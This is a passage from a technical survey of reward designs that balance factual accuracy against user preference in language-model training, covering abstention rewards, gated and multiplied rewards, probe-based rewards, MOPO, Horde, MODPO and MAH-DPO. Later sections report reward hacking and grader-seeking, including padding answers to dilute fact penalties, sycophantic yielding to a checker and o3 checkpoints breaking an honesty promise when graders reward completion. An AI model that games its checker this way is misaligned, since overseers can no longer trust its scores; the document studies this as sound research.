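Wei and colleagues also trained with abstention rewards of −0.5 and +0.5. The formula gives each value its own threshold, so the runs are a rough test of whether models respond to the incentive as expected in theory. These are results on CRAG with passages. Abstentions count as 0 in the second-to-last column and as half a point in the last.

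| Abstention reward | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Net score | Net score, half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | 38.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | 49.2 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 51.6 |

Raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to +0.5 made the model abstain on about ten more questions per hundred. Correct answers fell by 6.1 and wrong ones by 3.6, so if its other answers stayed the same, the model would have got about 63% of those ten right. This is between the thresholds of 50% and 75%, as predicted. The change from −0.5 to 0 fits the prediction less well. The model would have got only about 13% of the questions it stopped answering right, below the predicted 25% to 50%, so with a penalty for abstaining it was guessing even more than its reward justified.

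The paper concludes that a neutral reward of 0 for abstaining gives the best balance. This result partly follows from its main score, which also counts an abstention as 0. If an abstention is worth half a point to the user, the run that rewarded abstentions with +0.5 scores higher. A medical service might well value abstentions that highly, but a trivia app would not.

The grader can also upset the balance. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that checked answers with a simple rule-based checker, the model learned to abstain on nearly every question, getting 3.6% wrong and almost none right. They attributed this to the poorer signal from the rules. Rigid rules may have rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly. If a checker accepts only a share $s$ of correct answers, the confidence needed to justify answering rises from 50% to $0.5/s$, so at $s = 0.5$ the model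 gains nothing by answering, even when it is certain. In binary RAR, a checker that mistakenly finds contradictions would have a similar effect, because a single contradiction is enough to fail a long answer.

Wei and colleagues did not measure how well people liked the answers, but their baselines include a model trained by RLHF, with and without passages. Wu and colleagues had found that preference training reduced factual errors when the model and the annotators had passages to follow. Wei's figures suggest that the passages mattered. RLHF lowered Llama's wrong answers from 54.1% to 49.6% with passages, but raised them from 53.1% to 57.8% without passages, while correct answers fell from 32.1% to 20.7%. The Qwen model's errors moved in the same directions by about a point. On CRAG, however, errors fell even without passages.

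The experiment with a reward of −0.5 for abstaining also suggests what happens when a developer adds a preference signal to a three-way reward. Hosking and colleagues found that refusing a request lowered people's ratings more than any other fault. If a preference term scores an abstention half a point below an attempted answer, right or wrong, the confidence threshold for answering drops from 50% to 25%, as in the first row of the table. On CRAG, that row has 7.5 more wrong answers per hundred than the neutral one, and only 1.1 more correct. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 2 would restore the 50% threshold.

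## Rewards that are gated, multiplied or constrained

When a reward adds a preference term to a penalty for wrong answers, the preference term can undo the penalty, because a gain on one objective can offset a loss on the other. Developers have tried three ways to limit this. A gate varies the strength of the factual penalty with the quality of the answer. Multiplying the two scores makes a low score on either reduce the whole reward. A constraint sets a minimum score, and no gain elsewhere can make up for missing it. All three are nonlinear, so they can select compromises that a weighted sum would miss, but each has side effects.

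### A penalty that depends on the quality of the answer

Baichuan, a Chinese AI company, trains medical models with *rubrics*, which list what an answer should and should not contain. Once its previous model met the common items, the model added rarer clinical details for small gains, and this made false claims more likely. *Baichuan-M3* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added a fact-checker for the next model.

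The rubric score, $R_{\text{task}}$, runs from 0 to 1. It doesn't record which answers people like, but it takes the place of a preference signal here as a general measure of quality. The fact-checker splits the answer into claims, searches medical sources, and labels each claim supported, refuted or uncertain. The usual way to combine the two is to subtract the share of bad claims:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \alpha\,\frac{N_{\text{bad}}}{N_{\text{total}}}.$$

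Suppose an answer about a child's fever makes ten claims and two are wrong. With $\alpha = 1$, the penalty is 0.2. If the model adds ten true but trivial statements, such as "thermometers measure temperature", the penalty falls to 0.1, though the parent still reads both errors. Meta's researchers had seen the same kind of padding. A model can also avoid the penalty by leaving out most of the medical content.

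Against dilution, Dou and colleagues merge claims that mean nearly the same thing and give each remaining claim a weight $w_k$. Leaving out a tiny constant, the factual term is

$$R_{\text{fact}} = -\frac{\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{1}[\text{claim } k \text{ is refuted or uncertain}]}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

The weight is the claim's highest similarity in meaning to any sentence of the answer. Merging stops a model from lowering its penalty by restating one true fact ten times, since the ten versions count once and the penalty stays near 2/11. But ten different trivial facts, each in its own sentence, would still cut the penalty by about half, because each closely matches the sentence it came from and so gets a weight close to 1. The weight doesn't measure whether a claim matters to the patient. The rubrics may discourage padding more effectively, because Baichuan adds new items during training when it finds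 a common fault, and long-windedness was a fault of the earlier model.

The fact-checker can also confuse similar claims. To save time, it reuses old verdicts for claims that resemble earlier ones, which cuts searches by about 85%. The researchers admit that it may treat two claims with slightly different doses as the same. They rely on the merging and weighting to correct this, but those steps compare meanings in a similar way and could easily miss the same difference.

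The gate itself, written $g$ here, is an S-shaped function of the rubric score:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + g(R_{\text{task}})\,R_{\text{fact}}, \qquad g(R_{\text{task}}) = \sigma\!\left(10 \cdot \frac{R_{\text{task}} - 0.85}{0.2}\right).$$

The penalty has less than 1% of its full strength at a rubric score of 0.75, half at 0.85 and more than 99% at 0.95. This gate is meant to let the model learn to reason well before its errors are punished. However, the gate depends on each answer's score, not the stage of training, so a low-scoring answer receives almost no penalty for its false claims even at the end of training.

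The formula has another awkward property. If $h$ is the weighted share of bad claims, the reward changes with the rubric score at a rate of

$$\frac{dR}{dR_{\text{task}}} = 1 - 50\,h\,g\,(1-g).$$

In the middle of the gate this equals $1 - 12.5h$, which is negative whenever $h$ exceeds 8%, so improving an answer without fixing its errors lowers its reward. For example, an answer with $h = 0.2$ earns 0.79 at a rubric score of 0.81 but only 0.71 at 0.89. A model can respond by removing the errors, as Baichuan intends, or by keeping its answers mediocre.

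### What the gate achieved

The main results come from HealthBench, a set of health conversations that a judge grades by rubric.

| Model | HealthBench score | Refuted claims | Uncertain claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M3 without the factual term | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
| Baichuan-M3 | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |
| GPT-5.2-High | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% |

The factual term cut refuted and uncertain claims nearly in half and lowered quality by about one point. Without it, these claims made up 8.3% of the total, which probably put many answers in the range where the gate can lower the reward when an answer improves. The overall result was still good.

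A second experiment, starting from an earlier checkpoint, compared the new reward with a fixed penalty. With no penalty, the HealthBench score reached about 0.68 and the hallucination rate rose to 0.08. The fixed penalty lowered the hallucination rate but greatly reduced the HealthBench score. The new reward lowered the hallucination rate to about 0.035 and kept the HealthBench score near 0.665.

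That is good evidence for the new reward as a whole, but not for the gate in particular. The reward also merges claims and weights them, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these changes. It also compares the new reward with only one fixed penalty, and a lighter one might have done less damage. The evaluation used a slower and more careful version of the training fact-checker, so the two probably make some of the same mistakes.

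### Reading the reward from inside the model

Checking every claim by search is expensive. Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, tried to get the factual score from the model's *activations*, the large arrays of numbers it produces while processing text. A *probe* is a small network that predicts something from those numbers, such as whether a claim is false. Earlier work had found that activations can carry such information even when the model can't state it reliably.

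In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT write long answers to about 21,000 questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro then used web search to check about 5 million claims from those answers. It found 65% supported and 23% unsupported, and could not settle the rest. The researchers trained two probes on these labels. One marks where each checkable claim begins and ends, and the other estimates the probability that the claim is false.

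When that probability reaches 0.7, the model receives the claim again in a separate prompt, with a note that a grader has flagged it. The model then writes a short continuation that keeps, corrects or retracts the claim. In one answer about a US court case, the model had described a raid on a logging operation. After the flag, it wrote that there had been no such raid and that the government had seized company records.

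Corrections and retractions have separate probes because a good retraction only has to identify what was wrong and withdraw it, while a good correction must also supply the right fact. Before training, 69% of Gemma's retractions of false claims succeeded, compared with 15% of its corrections.

The paper describes the reward as a product:

$$R = \text{legible} \times \text{substantive} \times \text{probe score}.$$

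The first two terms are the untrained Gemma's yes-or-no judgments of whether the text is readable and whether it is specific enough to be useful. Multiplying by these terms gates the reward, so a vague correction scores 0 regardless of its probe score, while a specific one keeps its probe score. The detailed rules depart from the product in a few places. For instance, unreadable text gets −0.2 instead of 0, and the probe score can't fall below 0.1 or rise above 0.95.

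When rewards are multiplied this way, clear wording can't compensate for a wrong correction, because clarity beyond the required minimum adds nothing to the reward. Training therefore doesn't encourage any further improvement in clarity, so this design suits qualities that an answer either has or lacks.

The researchers estimate that scoring outputs with the probes for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with at least $344,000 for scoring the same outputs with Gemini and web search.

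### Keeping corrections and retractions in balance

Retracting is easier, so a model rewarded equally for both would mostly retract. The researchers therefore pay less for retractions. If the probes give a correction a probability $p_c$ of being good and a retraction a probability $p_r$, the rewards are roughly

$$R_{\text{correct}} = p_c, \qquad R_{\text{retract}} = 0.65\,(p_r - \lambda).$$

The value of $\lambda$ starts at 0 and changes during training to keep corrections and retractions at a ratio of 60 to 40. If $\hat r$ is the current share of retractions, each step applies

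$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + 0.2\,(\hat r - 0.4).$$

A correction initially has a higher expected reward than a retraction with $p_r = 0.8$ if it is more than 52% likely to succeed. If $\lambda$ rises to 0.2, the threshold drops to 39%. This works like the value TruthRL assigns to abstention, except that the training process sets the value itself. The constraint applies to the mix of actions across many answers and doesn't require a particular level of accuracy.

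The published results show the balance shifting. These are averages over three runs, as shares of the false claims that the probes caught:

| Training step | Corrected | Retracted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2% | 12.9% | 17.1% |
| 60 | 2.6% | 50.3% | 52.9% |
| 96 | 9.9% | 20.9% | 30.8% |
| 360 | 16.5% | 35.7% | 52.2% |

After 60 steps, the model had learned to retract half of the claims, which was easier than correcting them. Retractions then brought less reward, and the model learned to correct more of the claims. The combined total of retractions and corrections was no higher at the end than at step 60, but a reader would much rather have the right fact than a retraction. A reward or an evaluation that counted both equally would have missed this improvement.

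The final model still retracted successfully about twice as often as it corrected successfully. The constraint applies to what the model attempts, and corrections fail more often than retractions, so this gap doesn't mean that the constraint failed.

### What the 58% reduction measures

Prasad and colleagues report that their system, which uses the trained model together with the probes, reduces hallucinations by 58%. Most of that reduction doesn't come from the trained model alone.

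| Setting | False claims per answer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model by itself | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained model, with its corrections and retractions in the text | 9.6 | 45% |
| The same, after counting repaired claims as resolved | 7.4 | 58% |

The largest step, 35 percentage points, comes indirectly, because the model writes fewer false claims after a correction appears in the middle of an answer. It also makes slightly fewer claims in total, about 59 instead of 64, but that explains only a small part of the drop.

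The last step changes only how claims are counted. It subtracts about three corrected claims per answer and adds back about one true claim that the model wrongly challenged. The false claims remain in the text, each followed by its correction, so a reader who skims may still believe the false version.

The 58% reduction also relies on *best-of-32* sampling. For each flagged claim, the model writes 32 possible responses. The method selects the most common action among them, then the response of that type that the reward probe scores highest. This takes extra computation but adds little, since a single response per claim gives a reduction of about 57% by the paper's formula.

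Training matters more. The untrained Gemma achieves about 31% with the same probes and its own responses in the text. Ordinary fine-tuning on the graded responses raised this to 39% in a single run. So reinforcement learning accounts for close to half of the total, and the monitoring system accounts for the rest.

The effect on readers is less clear. Gemini preferred the trained model's answers to the original's 50.9% of the time, which is a tie, but the answers it compared contained no corrections or retractions. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether people would like answers repeatedly interrupted by corrections, and the large reduction was in that version. In about 3% of the answers with corrections, a mistaken early correction disrupted the rest. The answer about the court case, for example, later stated that the model had never heard of the case.

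### A floor under the other objectives

A developer could also maximize preference subject to a minimum level of accuracy. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, present a method for problems of this form, called MOPO, which learns directly from preference pairs. Let $p(y \succ y')$ be the probability that answer $y$ beats a comparison answer $y'$ on the main objective, and $q_k(y \succ y')$ the same for another objective $k$. MOPO solves

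$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[p(y \succ y')\big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[q_k(y \succ y')\big] \ge b_k \text{ for every } k.$$

Here $\tau$ is the weight of the KL penalty and $b_k$ is the floor. For any fixed set of multipliers $\lambda_k$, the best policy is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[p(y \succ y') + \textstyle\sum_k \lambda_k\, q_k(y \succ y')\big]\Big).$$

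The exponent is an ordinary weighted sum, but the method adjusts each $\lambda_k$ during training instead of keeping it fixed, much as Szepesvári proposed.

The floor applies only to averages. In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers asked for answers within a range of lengths. The mean length was within the range each time, but individual answers could still have fallen outside it.

Using pairs also limits how a developer can set the accuracy floor, because a pair shows which answer is more accurate but not how accurate either one is. A developer could require the model to be more accurate than a comparison model 60% of the time, but couldn't require that evidence support 90% of the model's claims.

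Agnihotri and colleagues apply the floor to a deliberately pessimistic estimate, because a finite dataset can make a policy look better than it is. They also regularly reset each floor to a fraction of the level that an earlier version of the policy reached, because nobody knows in advance which floors are achievable. These resets weaken the guarantee. With a fraction of 0.9, a policy that dropped to its floor after each of ten resets would keep only about 35% of its original level. For factual accuracy, a developer would probably want a fixed floor.

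MOPO has not been tested for factual accuracy against outside evidence. The closest experiments used three existing reward models to score summaries of Reddit posts for general preference, lack of hallucination and faithfulness to the post. Faithfulness to the post does not ensure factual accuracy, because a summary can faithfully repeat the post's errors.

MOPO's results for general preference and faithfulness are mixed, although the paper describes it as matching or surpassing its competitors. With two of five language models, a version of MOPO had the best scores on both objectives. With the other three, a competing method did at least as well as either version of MOPO on both. Most of these gaps are no larger than the variation between runs. MOPO did better when the two objectives were lack of hallucination and faithfulness, but these overlap so heavily that the comparison hardly tests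 how it handles conflicting objectives.

### Four rules applied to the same answers

A few invented answers illustrate the differences between these rules. Quality below is a rubric or preference score, and accuracy is factual precision. The sum adds the two, which ranks answers in the same order as a fixed penalty with $\alpha = 1$. The gate is Baichuan's, with equal weights on all claims. The floor gives an answer its quality score if its accuracy is at least 0.6, and zero otherwise.

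| Answer | Quality | Accuracy | Sum | Product | Gate | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 0.65 | 1.00 | **1.65** | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Balanced | 0.75 | 0.88 | 1.63 | **0.66** | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Polished | 0.95 | 0.65 | 1.60 | 0.62 | 0.60 | **0.95** |
| Shaky | 0.78 | 0.40 | 1.18 | 0.31 | **0.76** | 0 |

Each rule picks a different winner. The numbers are chosen to make that happen, but none of them is extreme.

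The terse answer wins under the sum because its perfect accuracy outweighs its low quality. The balanced answer wins under the product because each point of accuracy adds more when quality is high, and each point of quality adds more when accuracy is high. The polished answer wins under the floor, although its accuracy only just clears the minimum. Raising the floor to 0.8 would make the balanced answer win, so the winner depends on the level of the floor as well as the choice of rule.

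The gate picks an answer that is 60% wrong because the answer's quality, 0.78, is too low to trigger much of the penalty. If the writing improved to 0.95 and the errors stayed, the reward would fall from 0.76 to 0.35. This case is much worse than anything in Baichuan's results, where the answers contain far fewer errors. But the order of priorities is the same, because the gate rewards quality first and penalizes errors heavily only once quality is high. A developer with the opposite priorities should reverse the gate and reward quality only once an answer is accurate enough, as the floor does when it applies to each answer.

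### Accuracy or the checker's approval

However a developer combines the scores, the factual score still comes from a checker. A model can raise that score by being right or by learning what the checker accepts. Where the checker is correct, the answers it accepts are also right, so the developer can't tell from a rising score alone which of the two the model is learning.

Probes make the problem more pressing, because a model could in principle learn to alter its own activations so that the probes give wrong results. Prasad and colleagues guarded against this by running the probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which reads the trained model's output. The trained model can therefore influence the reward only through the text it writes.

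Their results suggest that the model learned to correct errors. Gemini, with web search, graded the final responses, and successful corrections rose from 4.2% to 16.5%, which would not have happened if the model had only learned phrases that scored well on the probes. Best-of-32 selection worked just as well when the researchers ran the probes on the trained model's activations instead of the frozen copy's, so training had not made the probes less effective. One weakness is that the probes were trained on Gemini's labels, so errors that Gemini misses would go unnoticed in both training and grading, although the researchers also checked more than 500 examples by hand.

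The trained model's unaided answers contained 10% fewer false claims, even though the reward scored only corrections and retractions, never the original answers. This small gain may be the best evidence. The model hadn't just become more cautious, since the number of claims per answer hardly changed (63.4 compared with 63.6).

The choice of checker matters. In an earlier version of the project, the researchers trained the model on Gemma's own written ratings instead of probe scores, and it became less accurate. They didn't repeat the experiment with the final method, so the comparison is only rough.

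The same paper also contains a sign of the opposite problem. The probes sometimes flag true claims. Before training, the model kept such claims 29% to 44% of the time when its responses appeared in the text. After training, it almost never did, because keeping a claim always scored 0. The model had learned to give in whenever a prompt included a grader's objection. This helps on average because most flags are correct, but the model loses nearly one true claim per answer, and its behavior looks a lot like sycophancy toward the checker.

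Baichuan's researchers compared the false claims their model wrote with the beliefs its internal state suggested. After training with the factual term, the share of refuted claims that matched those beliefs rose clearly, to 44.9%. They conclude that most remaining errors are honest mistakes, but 44.9% is less than half. The increase does suggest that training mainly reduced false claims that did not match the model's apparent beliefs.

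None of these tests changes what the model believes about its checker. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed such beliefs to study other kinds of behavior. They define *reward-seeking* as how much a model's behavior depends on what it believes a grader rewards. By this definition, the Gemma model's habit of giving in need not be reward-seeking, because a model can pick up a rewarded habit without having any beliefs about a grader.

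Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader rewards finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The documents describe only what each side wants, not how AI models behave, so the copies have no described behavior to imitate. Any difference in how the two copies act must therefore come from their beliefs about the grader and the leadership.

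They applied this to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor it would be honest and could finish a coding task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | When the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
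| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on whether honesty seemed likely to score well. Tests of coding style showed a similar trend, with later versions siding more with the grader over users and leadership across 14 sets of tasks. The results changed much less when the documents set two parties other than the grader against each other. The researchers also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. Its behavior shifted by an average of 86 percentage points in response to the grader, compared with 33 for the original.

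These results don't show that training on factual accuracy has the same effect. The experiments covered coding, and developers normally add safety training before release. Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of tasks they tested. But their argument about why reward-seeking is hard to remove applies to factual accuracy training too. A model that correctly predicts its fact-checker's verdicts gets full reward, so training can't discourage that strategy.

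A similar experiment could be done on factual accuracy. One copy of a model would learn from documents that graders reward precise dates whether or not they are true, while readers want only dates the model is sure of. The other copy would learn the reverse. If the first copy invented many more dates than the second, its accuracy would depend on being checked.

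## Keeping the objectives separate: Horde and models with adjustable weights

Weights, gates and floors all fix the balance between accuracy and preference during training. A developer who does not yet know what balance users will want, as in the unknown-weights scenario, has to keep the objectives separate for longer. An early large-scale design that did this came from robotics. In *Horde*, Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011) built a robot controller from many small learners called *demons*. Each demon learns the answer to one question, and all learn from the same stream of experience.

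### How Horde defines a question

A value function ordinarily predicts how much reward an agent will collect. Sutton and colleagues use the same mathematics to predict anything the robot can measure. Four settings define a demon's question:

- the policy $\pi$, which is the behavior the question is about
- the reward $r(s)$, the amount to count on reaching state $s$
- the termination function $\gamma(s)$, the probability that counting continues after state $s$
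- the terminal reward $z(s)$, an amount added once, when counting stops.

The answer is a *general value function*:

$$q(s,a;\pi,\gamma,r,z) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=t+1}^{T} r(S_k) + z(S_T) \,\Big|\, S_t = s,\; A_t = a,\; A_{t+1:T-1}\sim\pi,\; T\sim\gamma\Big],$$

where $T$ is the step at which counting stops. The usual discounted return is the special case with a constant $\gamma$ and no terminal reward.

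In a board game, the function predicts who will win if $r = 0$ and $z$ is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If $r = 1$ and $z = 0$, it predicts how many moves are left. Both predictions concern the same moves, and neither depends on what the player is trying to achieve. The counting can also stop before the game ends, so a third prediction could cover only the moves up to the halfway point.

A *prediction demon* has a fixed policy and learns what would happen under it. A *control demon* learns how to bring something about, because its policy is to take the action with the highest value under its current estimate. One demon can build on another. For example, a control demon might learn to follow a wall, and a prediction demon might then learn whether the light will be bright at the end of the wall.

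The robot can follow only one policy at a time, so most demons have to learn *off-policy*, from actions that another policy chose. The learning algorithm, GQ(λ), passes each prediction error back to the steps that led up to it. At every step, it multiplies the amount passed back by $\pi(a)/b(a)$, the probability of the action under the demon's policy divided by its probability under the policy driving the robot. If the demon's policy would never take that action, the ratio is zero, and later errors aren't passed back to earlier steps. The demon can therefore learn from a few matching steps in a row, without a complete run of its own behavior.

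### What the robot learned

The robot, called the Critterbot, had three wheels and sensors for light, heat, sound, magnetic fields and nearby obstacles. The first two experiments each used one prediction demon. The first demon learned to predict how many time steps, each about 30 milliseconds long, remained before the robot would reach a wall. The second learned to predict how long the robot would take to stop spinning, and it adjusted when the researchers lifted the robot off the carpet and later put it down on a wooden floor.

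In the third experiment, eight control demons trained at once while the robot spun left, spun right or stopped at random. Each learned to maximize a different sensor reading. After 100,000 steps, all eight had learned near-optimal behavior, although the robot had never followed any of their policies during training. A single demon that controlled the robot during its own training needed about 25,000 steps, so training eight in turn would have taken about 200,000. Training them in parallel halved the time, and with more demons it would have saved even more.

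In the last experiment, the robot had 27 possible wheel movements and wandered around a pen at random for about 8.5 hours. A control demon learned from that data to seek a lamp. When the researchers placed the robot facing away from the lamp and gave the demon control, the robot typically turned at once and drove toward the light.

White, Modayil and Sutton (2018), in *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning*, tested the design on a larger scale. They combined 53 sensors, five simple policies and three time horizons into 795 predictions, which an ordinary laptop updated ten times a second. After 7.3 hours, the average error was lower than it would have been from always predicting the mean, which is a modest standard. Earlier runs with more aggressive learning rates had diverged. To check the predictions about each policy, the robot had to stop learning and follow that policy, and these tests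 took up half of the data. White and colleagues then developed a running estimate of the learning error that needs no such tests, and used it to learn about a thousand policies at once.

### From robots to language models

Both papers are about robots. Applying the design to language models is an interpretation that Sutton and colleagues did not propose, but the definitions transfer easily. In the table below, the policy is the language model and counting stops at the end of the answer.

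| Question about an unfinished answer | Reward $r$ | Terminal reward $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| What share of its claims will evidence support? | 0 | Factual precision of the finished answer |
| How well will a reader like it? | 0 | Preference score of the finished answer |
| How many more unsupported claims will it make? | 1 for each such claim | 0 |

One set of answers can train all three estimates. A fact-checker and a group of readers score the same texts, and neither score has to depend on the other. If the developer later wants to estimate sycophancy, the old answers only need new labels.

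The set of answers limits what a model can learn from it. The Critterbot's random movements covered nearly everything it could do. Random text is useless, however, so a language model's record contains only the kinds of answers it tends to write. If the model never abstained, it can't learn from the record how readers would react to an abstention.

Horde also has no rule for weighing its demons against each other. In the experiments, the researchers gave control to one demon at a time, and they acknowledge that they made "only suggestive comments" about how to use the knowledge. A weighted sum might seem to fill this gap, and for prediction demons that share a policy it does:

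$$w\,q_{\text{acc}}^{\pi} + (1-w)\,q_{\text{pref}}^{\pi} = q^{\pi}_{\,w\,\text{acc}\,+\,(1-w)\,\text{pref}}.$$

The equation fails for control demons, because each one's estimate assumes that its own policy will be followed. Of the three invented policies from the second section, an accuracy demon would choose A and estimate an accuracy of 0.9. A preference demon would choose B and estimate a preference score of 0.9. The equal-weight average of their estimates is 0.9, but no policy scores more than 0.6 at those weights. The distinction matters for language models because some methods combine estimates for one policy, while others combine policies that were each trained for a different objective.

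### MODPO: one model for each weighting

The most direct way to let customers choose how to weight the objectives is to train a separate model for each weighting. Doing this with reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced MODPO, which extends DPO to several objectives and needs less.

MODPO needs preference pairs for one objective and a reward model for every other. Let $w$ be the weight on preference and $1-w$ the weight on factuality. Let $m$ again be the rise in the log-odds of the answer that readers preferred, and $\Delta_{\text{fact}}$ its factuality reward minus that of the other answer. The loss is

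$$L = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta m - (1-w)\,\Delta_{\text{fact}}}{w}\right).$$

At $w = 1$ this is ordinary DPO. Otherwise the second term is a margin, similar in form to the one in F-DPO. Suppose $\Delta_{\text{pref}}$ is the gap in preference reward that would explain the readers' choices. The loss is lowest when the expression in brackets equals that gap, which gives

$$\beta m = w\,\Delta_{\text{pref}} + (1-w)\,\Delta_{\text{fact}}.$$

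This is the weighted sum of the two rewards, and Zhou and colleagues prove that MODPO has the same best policy as reinforcement learning on that sum. For example, suppose a charming answer's preference reward is 1 point higher than another answer's, but its factuality reward is 2 points lower. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $w = 0.5$, training cuts the charming answer's odds against the other to about 37% of what they were. With $w = 0.8$, it multiplies them by about 2.2. Training raises the charming answer's odds only when $w$ is above $2/3$.

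The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on QA-FEEDBACK, Wu and colleagues' question-answering data, and paired preference with relevance, factuality and completeness, one at a time. They used preference weights of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. MODPO gave better trade-offs than reinforcement learning on the weighted sum, most clearly for relevance and factuality. The researchers suggest this may be because those two reward models give only +1 or −1 for each piece of text, which makes reinforcement learning noisier when the preference reward is continuous.

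One model took 9.4 GPU hours to train, compared with 34.0 for reinforcement learning, so four weightings take about 38 GPU hours instead of 136. Total training time still grows with each weighting, and a customer who wants a balance that no existing model was trained for must wait for a new one.

The evidence on accuracy is thin. The results appear as curves without numerical values. The same factuality reward model guided the training and scored the answers, and nobody checked the claims independently. One published example shows why an independent check matters. Asked how many Indian states were under the Congress party, the model trained on preference alone replied 28 and listed them. The model with a weight of 0.9 on factuality replied "29 states and 7 union territories". Zhou and colleagues present the second answer as having less hallucination, but according to the supplied passage,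 the Congress-led alliance governed three states and one union territory, so both answers are badly wrong. The second answer took its numbers from another passage, which gives the total number of states and territories in India.

When preference had little weight, the models sometimes copied whole passages, as Wu and colleagues' models had. When Zhou and colleagues extended the test to three objectives, they dropped completeness from one version because a model can satisfy both completeness and factuality by copying a passage.

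### MAH-DPO: one output head per objective

A language model's last layer, or *output head*, turns its internal state into a score for every possible next token. In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) give one model a separate head for each objective. They call the training method MAH-DPO (multi-action-head DPO) and the wider system MAHALO.

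All the heads start as slightly perturbed copies of the original one. Each preference pair belongs to one objective and trains that objective's head, along with the rest of the network, which the heads share. When the model answers, it adds up the heads' token scores $z_i$ with adjustable weights:

$$\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \operatorname{softmax}\Big(\sum_i w_i\, z_i\Big).$$

Suppose a model is writing a sentence about Kilimanjaro and must either give an eruption date or say that no eruption is on record. The accuracy head gives the date a probability of 10% and the approval head gives it 90%, with the rest going to the other wording. With equal weights, the two wordings are equally likely. With weights of 0.8 for accuracy and 0.2 for approval, the date's probability falls to about 21%.

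This mixing only approximates the ideal policy for the weighted sum of the objectives, because it works token by token and each head's score for the next token is calculated as if the same head will generate the rest of the answer. Averaging Horde's control demons has the same problem. The mixing would be exact if the heads scored complete answers and each was the ideal KL-penalized policy for its objective.

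Shen and colleagues tested the method on mathematics, programming tutorials and general questions. Only the general questions had an objective close to factual accuracy. For these they used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which a language model rated answers for helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 to 60,000 pairs per objective. Reward models scored the results, and no one checked the answers against evidence, so the truthfulness column below shows a reward model's estimate of how true the answers were.

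| Training | Helpfulness | Honesty | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.580 | 0.304 | 0.189 |
| Ordinary DPO on all the pairs | 0.604 | 0.306 | 0.201 |
| PPO on an equal-weight sum | 0.676 | 0.292 | 0.146 |
| MODPO | 0.618 | 0.348 | 0.233 |
| MAH-DPO, helpfulness head | 0.631 | 0.347 | 0.224 |
| MAH-DPO, honesty head | 0.626 | 0.352 | 0.230 |
| MAH-DPO, truthfulness head | 0.626 | 0.346 | 0.229 |
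| MAH-DPO, helpfulness and honesty heads | 0.641 | 0.369 | 0.246 |
| MAH-DPO, all three heads | 0.639 | 0.369 | 0.248 |

The PPO run shows a risk of adding rewards. The model became more helpful but less truthful than it was before training, even though honesty and truthfulness together made up two thirds of the reward and the researchers had normalized all three scores. They report only one set of weights, so different weights might have worked better.

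MAH-DPO improved all three scores. With two heads instead of one, answers took only 13% longer to generate and the model needed only 7% more memory. A developer trains and stores a single model, no matter how many weightings customers want.

### How much the head weights control

The weights had very little effect on truthfulness. Moving all the weight from the helpfulness head to the truthfulness head raised the truthfulness score from 0.224 to 0.229, less than the variation between runs. An equal mix of the helpfulness and honesty heads, with no weight on the truthfulness head, scored 0.246.

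Mixing two heads also did better than either head alone on every objective. A trade-off would have put the mix between the two heads, so the gain probably comes from averaging similar predictors. The heads began as near copies, and most of the training may have gone into the network they share. The ratings were also correlated (0.74 between truthfulness and honesty, 0.49 between truthfulness and helpfulness), which leaves less for separate heads to specialize in.

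Mathematics gave a similar result. The accuracy head solved 73.5% of problems and the engagement head 72.7%. A judge found 87% of the accuracy head's solutions engaging and 88% of the engagement head's, compared with 50% for the original model. Shen and colleagues describe this as smooth control with limited interference between objectives. The interference is limited, but switching heads also gives little control, since it changes each score by only about one percentage point.

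For a harder test, Shen and colleagues trained on 7,500 pairs in which helpfulness and honesty favored different answers. The helpfulness head scored 0.620 on helpfulness and 0.350 on honesty, and the honesty head scored 0.605 and 0.360. The heads now differed in the expected directions, but still only slightly. Ordinary DPO on the same pairs fell to 0.340 on helpfulness and 0.073 on honesty. This is surprising because contradictory pairs should roughly cancel out and leave a model near where it started. They attribute the drop to contradictory signals in a single head, but they don't explain why the model ended up so far below its starting point.

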